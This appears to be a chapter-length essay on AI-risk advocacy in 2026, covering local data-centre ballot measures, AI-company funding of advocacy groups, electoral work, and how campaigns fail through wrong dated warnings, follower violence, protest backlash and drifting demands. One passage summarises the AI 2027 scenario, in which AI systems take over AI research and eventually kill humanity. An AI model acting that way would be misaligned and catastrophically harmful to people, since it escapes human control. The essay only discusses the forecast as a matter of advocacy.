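On 3 November, voters in ten states chose tighter limits in 40 of 41 local measures on data centres, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts differ slightly. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that counted 44 successful restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) cites the elections site Ballotpedia, which counted 47 measures decided over the whole year, 46 of which went against the industry. The exception usually given is Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects.

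Across all the measures, 77% of voters rejected data-centre development, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so opponents were already organised in many of these towns. But national polls also find majorities against local data centres, and the results show that the industry can lose heavily when people vote on it directly.

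The data-centre measures provide very little evidence of public concern about catastrophic risk. They dealt with electricity demand, the size of buildings, tax incentives and the public's say in approvals. Many were fairly limited, such as a cap of 25 megawatts or a pause of 180 days, although the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard banned data centres outright. When people explained their opposition in their own words in the August survey in The Conversation, 28% of answers mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry, a category much broader than fear of extinction.

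The measures may not slow frontier development either. A company that can't build in one Ohio town can build elsewhere and train the same model there. According to National Law Review, existing data centres should become more valuable because they will face less new competition. But a national moratorium of the kind Lasher supports could limit the total computing power available for training. An advocate who wants such a limit can honestly join the campaign, but one who only wants safety tests has less reason to.

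### The trouble with company money

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given $1 million of his own money to the Public First network. Critics say this makes AI safety look like one company's campaign against another. HR NEWS describes the contest as "one slice of the AI industry against another", with commercial interests on both sides. Lasher said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either of the two big AI companies that had taken an interest in his seat.

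This is a serious problem for advocates, because sceptics already gave distrust of advocates' motives as one reason for ignoring them. A voter who hears that AI is dangerous, and then learns that an AI company helped to pay for the message, may reasonably wonder how the company benefits. Regulation could suit a company rich enough to comply with it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public during the campaign, and strict rules for its competitors might have raised the share price.

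Anthropic explained the gift by saying it doesn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments decide AI policy, Capital Brief reported. It gave the money on the condition that Public First Action not use it on elections. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the company had given nothing more by the end of June, when the group announced that total. So at most a quarter of the money came from Anthropic. The organisers say donations surged because people were angry about industry spending against candidates who favour regulation.

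The reply answers the cruder version of the charge, since Public First has many other donors and transparency rules would bind Anthropic too. But the condition on the gift is a weaker barrier than it sounds, because if Anthropic pays for a group's lobbying, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

Advocates who are independent of Anthropic may still be unable to prove it to a stranger. Refusing money from AI companies would help most, though it would be expensive. Otherwise, a group could name all its large donors, including those who give to its nonprofit, and publicly support at least one rule that Anthropic opposes.

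### Whether to take part

The best argument for electoral work is that it matters who writes the laws. Wiener and Rutinel know AI policy better than most new members of Congress, and a briefing can't give an indifferent legislator their knowledge or interest. If advocates stay out of elections, a politician who challenges the industry may also have to face its advertising alone.

Their opponents have the easier task, however. A federal AI law has to pass both houses and avoid a veto, while the industry only has to stop it at one of these stages. Advocates would need to win many seats, in both parties, to pass a law that the industry could block with a few.

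Advocates may also be paying for pressure that voters would apply anyway. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of being on the wrong side of voters than of the industry's money. If he is right, another $15 million for a candidate like Bores would achieve less than it seems to. But an organised group that can reward and punish politicians would be more useful if they forget the voters after the election.

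Most advocates face a smaller decision than this. An advocate who volunteers in her own name for a candidate she admires risks very little. A research group that briefs both parties could instead send every candidate in a district the same questions about AI testing and reporting, and publish the answers in full without recommending anyone. Voters would learn where the candidates stand, and the winner would have made a public promise.

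## How public advocacy goes wrong and how to tell

Some failures of public advocacy are obvious quickly, such as backing a candidate who loses, but others can go unnoticed for years, especially if the campaign's staff mostly look at the size of its mailing list. Critics of AI risk campaigns worry most about warnings that turn out wrong, violence by a follower, anger at disruptive protests, and demands that would do nothing to reduce the risk.

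### Warnings that fail

Including a date makes a warning memorable, but also easy to disprove. Someone who says that AI could kill everyone within ten years usually has conditions in mind, such as companies continuing to develop AI at their present pace. Headline writers tend to drop the conditions and keep the date. If the date then passes without a disaster, opponents can quote the warning for decades.

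The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened his bestseller *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed far fewer. In 2009 he and his wife Anne defended the book for drawing attention to environmental problems, and said its most serious flaw might be that it was too optimistic about the future. That defence probably didn't win back anyone who had stopped trusting them.

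The best-known AI scenario with specific dates is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and, in one of the scenario's two endings, kill humanity around 2030. In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things were moving somewhat slower than in the scenario. He said his own estimate had already been later than 2027 when the scenario was published, and was now around 2030 with a lot of uncertainty. It is too early to call the forecast a failure, particularly after the events of 2026. But many people took a more definite prediction from the title than its lead author believed.

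Nobody seems to have counted how often AI warnings turn out to be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute scored experts and superforecasters on AI progress and found that since 2022 they have underestimated it more often than they have overestimated it. People in the field don't see exaggeration as their main fault either. In a survey from about two years ago, described in Transformer, 17 prominent AI safety experts complained most about overly theoretical arguments and insularity. But insiders may not be the best judges, because they know the conditions attached to the warnings, which the public never hears.

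Defenders of dated warnings have a point when they say that people ignore vague warnings, and that a forecast nobody can check is no more honest than one with a date. An advocate can give a range of dates, state in the same sentence the conditions the forecast depends on, and say when she will report on how accurate it was. If it was wrong, she should say so before her opponents do.

An advocacy group can catch overstatement early by checking whether it publishes stronger claims than its staff believe. Once a quarter, the director can ask staff to write down their own probabilities anonymously, then compare them with the group's leaflets. If the leaflets express more confidence than most of the staff have, she can correct them before any predicted date has passed.

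### Violence by a follower

Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, injuring nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at the company's headquarters, which he had allegedly threatened to burn down. According to the US Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he was carrying a document that called for the killing of AI executives and investors. His writings also warned of "impending extinction", according to court filings reported in WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026).

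On 5 May the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's CEO pleaded not guilty in state court to charges that include attempted murder and attempted arson. He also faces federal charges. His public defender says he had acute psychosis at the time and is now being treated. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that on 8 July a judge set his preliminary hearing for 19 August. At that point prosecutors had not proved any of the charges.

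Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. The group says none of them explicitly called for violence. Fortune (2026) reports that one, from December 2025, read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The Future of Life Institute's chief executive condemned the attack the same day.

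Some Silicon Valley figures accused AI critics of inspiring political violence, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports. The reasoning behind the accusation is that someone who is certain that a few companies are about to kill everyone may decide that attacking one person is the lesser evil.

Transformer sets out that reasoning too, but argues that organised politics makes violence less likely by giving angry people something lawful to do. It points out that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to the attacks on oil executives one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people.

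The climate comparison is only partly reassuring. Thousands of companies contribute to climate damage, which builds up over decades, while AI risk advocates warn that a handful of companies with famous leaders could cause a catastrophe within a few years. That would make it much easier for an unstable person to pick a target.

The attack does not clearly support the argument about lawful outlets either. Moreno-Gama had publicly advocated peaceful measures, according to his lawyer, so he apparently knew of a lawful outlet and had used it. But 34 messages in two years hardly amount to belonging to a group. If he had met regularly with other volunteers, someone might have noticed that he was unwell.

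The reaction online suggests that people can approve of such attacks without fearing extinction. People in AI safety mostly condemned this one, while many outsiders joked about it or asked how to pay the suspect's bail. Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing a health insurance executive in 2024, had drawn some of the same enthusiasm, and that case had nothing to do with extinction. Anger at rich executives would remain even if advocates stopped mentioning extinction. A broad movement built on that anger could attract more people who approve of violence than a small movement worried about superintelligence does.

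The belief that extinction is near can probably give a rare, troubled person a reason to attack someone. Nobody seems to have measured how rare such people are, and we can't estimate it from a single defendant who may have been psychotic. Advocates therefore have good reason to be careful about how they talk, though not to hide what they think. "This technology could kill everyone, and we need a law" describes a danger and a lawful response to it. Calling named executives murderers adds nothing to the argument and gives listeners someone to attack.

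The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, hired John Sherman, the former television producer, as director of public engagement. A little over two weeks later, according to Transformer, it parted ways with him over careless remarks in podcast clips. He had said that the right response to the AI race was to go to the country's AI laboratories and "burn them down". The organisation said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down once they learnt that companies were risking their lives.

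His explanation may well be sincere, but people who heard only the clip would have missed it. Parting with him was reasonable for an organisation whose influence depends on sounding careful. It could have avoided the incident by listening to a few hours of his podcast before hiring him.

Early signs of violence are hard to recognise. A phrase like "It's time to actually act" could appear in any campaign's fundraising email. A clearer sign came when Moreno-Gama discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of an AI podcast, according to the Colorado broadcaster KRDO. That exchange was not on PauseAI's server, so its moderators could have read every message there and missed it.

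People who know a member personally may notice more. In November 2025 Stop AI, a more confrontational group, became worried about a member who had gone missing. It knew of no specific threat, but it alerted security staff at the large AI companies and published a warning. *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist* includes a message telling the man that his colleagues cared about him and that he hadn't yet crossed a line he couldn't come back from. PauseAI's American branch, which operates separately, said its volunteers must sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. Such an agreement won't restrain someone in a psychotic crisis, but it makes it easier to remove a volunteer who starts talking about hurting people. Every group should also name a person to whom members can report such talk.

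### Anger at disruptive protests

Blocking a road gets protesters news coverage that a small lawful march usually doesn't. But the drivers they delay may turn against the cause, and against moderate groups that weren't involved. Most of the research on whether this happens is about climate activism.

In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. When the second group used radical tactics such as destroying property, people supported the moderate group more, because it seemed less radical by comparison. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect.

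Social Change Lab, the British group behind the petition trial, found something similar in a survey. It questioned the same people before and after Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, blocked the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. But the survey had no comparison group, so something else in the news could explain part of the change.

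*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a randomised trial. Vandeweerdt's team showed 100 British news articles about disruptive environmental protests, most of them by Just Stop Oil, to about 26 people each, then compared 2,573 readers with 649 people who had read no article.

| Attitude | Without an article | Change after reading one |
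|---|---|---|
| Named the environment as a top problem facing Britain | 13% | +13 |
| Supported three environmental policies on average | 47% | +3 |
| "I see myself as an environmentalist" | 54% | −5 |

The changes are almost certainly in percentage points, because a relative rise of 13% from a starting level of 13% would be less than two points, too small for a trial of this size to detect. The rise in policy support is the least certain result, since a simple comparison of groups this size has a margin of error of about four points. The trial found no measurable effect on concern about climate change or on what people intended to do.

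Disruption may not explain much of the jump in salience, because the comparison group read nothing and any article about the environment might have brought the subject to mind. Readers also supported the policies slightly more but were slightly less willing to identify with the people demanding them. Vandeweerdt leans towards thinking the protests did more good than harm. When her team asked twelve colleagues which effect mattered more, six leaned towards policy support, one chose environmentalist identity, and five were too unsure to say.

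The balance could easily be worse for AI. Most Americans already tell pollsters that they want AI regulated, so protests have little room to raise support for regulation. Advocates are short of people who care enough to act, and people who don't want to be associated with the protesters are less likely to join.

Moderate AI groups may also gain less from the contrast with radical ones, because few people have heard of either. After the attack on Altman's home, Fortune covered PauseAI and Stop AI together as groups facing questions. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, was flying to Washington to prepare a peaceful demonstration and meet members of Congress, and when she landed, people wanted to ask her about the suspect.

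So far AI protests have been too small for a national backlash. The Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco in March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. To find out whether a bigger or more disruptive protest is doing harm, an organiser should ask people who heard about it whether they support the rule she wants and, separately, whether they would join a group that supports it. If support for the rule holds steady but willingness to join falls, she is losing possible volunteers, which ordinary polls on regulation may not show.

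### Demands that drift

AI-generated coverage of that March protest showed a dense crowd and a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS". The real crowd was small, and it wanted the heads of AI companies to commit to pausing development if everyone else did too, which is a less familiar demand than saving jobs.

When people repeat an advocate's argument, they usually drop its conditions first. In his TIME article, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium and said governments should be willing to enforce it, if necessary, by destroying a rogue data centre from the air. Critics often shortened this to a call to bomb data centres. With no mention of governments or a moratorium, that sounds like an incitement to private violence.

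A demand can also drift because supporters prefer something else. Leicht fears that nobody can steer a large movement back once this happens. Alex McCoy, the coalition builder at Humans First, is less worried. He told Transformer that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, which he calls "symptoms". He sees the underlying problem as a group of billionaire investors and executives who answer to nobody.

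McCoy may be right about who has too much power, but fixing that wouldn't necessarily prevent a catastrophe. A publicly owned laboratory with an elected board could also lose control of a superintelligence. An advocate can test any demand by asking what would change at the companies building the most powerful systems if the government granted it in full. A town's ban on data centres would change very little there, but a law requiring outside testing before a company uses a model internally might let somebody catch a dangerous one in time.

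There is no good count of how often demands drift, but coalitions make it easy to overstate support for any one demand. About half of the 300 people at London's march in February came with a group that campaigns on AI's present harms. The organisers were open about this, but anyone who cites the march as 300 people demanding a pause is probably doubling the true number.

The earliest sign is that supporters can't say what they are campaigning for. An organiser can ask twenty of them at the end of a meeting to write down the demand and how it would reduce the risk. If several get the demand wrong, the leaflet or the speaker probably needs to change.

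PauseAI guards against drift by putting its demand in its name. This makes the demand hard to dilute, but also hard to change if a pause stops being the best policy. Other groups will have to correct their supporters as they go, starting with a private message, since most people who get a demand wrong are trying to help. If the mistake has already spread, the group should correct it in public, in words that supporters can reuse:

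> Some of our supporters have said that stopping the data centre here would prevent an AI catastrophe. It wouldn't, because the company could train the same model somewhere else. People who live nearby have good reasons to want a say, and we hope they get one. We're asking for a law that makes companies let outsiders test their most powerful models before anyone uses them.

A group has to correct a mistaken version of its argument even when that version is winning support, which is when leaders will least want to. If a volunteer repeats the claim after being corrected, the group can stop letting him speak for it without expelling him. It should immediately expel anyone who calls for violence.

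### When to change course or stop

Before she starts, an advocate should decide what results would make her stop. Once she has put in a year's work and has staff to pay, almost any result will look like a reason to continue. The thresholds below are judgements that no study has established.

| What to track | Change course if | Stop the campaign if |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the speaker among sceptical listeners | It falls among people who heard the message | It falls again with a new message and a new speaker |
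| What people do six months later, such as writing to a legislator | More people believe in the risk but no more of them act | Two campaigns in a row leave no detectable effect |
| Support for the specific rule in each party | The gap between parties widens among people who heard the message | Sponsors from one party withdraw and give the campaign as their reason |
| What supporters think the demand is | More than a quarter describe something that wouldn't reduce the risk | Corrections fail and most of the campaign's work now serves another demand |
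| Talk of harming people | Anyone reports it, even as a joke | People keep using the group's material to justify violence after it has changed the wording |

A credible threat to a person is a matter for the police that day, whatever the rest of the table shows.

The first three rows need a comparison with similar people who didn't hear the message. According to Vandeweerdt, British attitudes became less pro-environmental over the same years that disruptive protests seem to have helped slightly. A campaigner who looked only at the trend would have concluded that the protests were failing. AI campaigners active in July 2026 could just as easily make the opposite mistake and take credit for worry that OpenAI's agents had caused.

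Good comparisons are expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point change in a view that half the public holds, a pollster needs about 4,400 people who heard the message and as many who didn't. A volunteer group can't pay for that, but several groups could share one survey and start their campaigns in randomly chosen towns. Even a group with no money can find out whether its supporters understand the demand and whether officials still return its calls.

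Someone who doesn't depend on the campaign for a salary should read the results and say whether the campaign has crossed a line and should stop. Stopping might mean dropping one slogan, leaving a coalition or ending all public work. The advocate could still brief officials and answer journalists' questions honestly. She should also publish what went wrong, because otherwise the next group may spend its first year making the same mistake.
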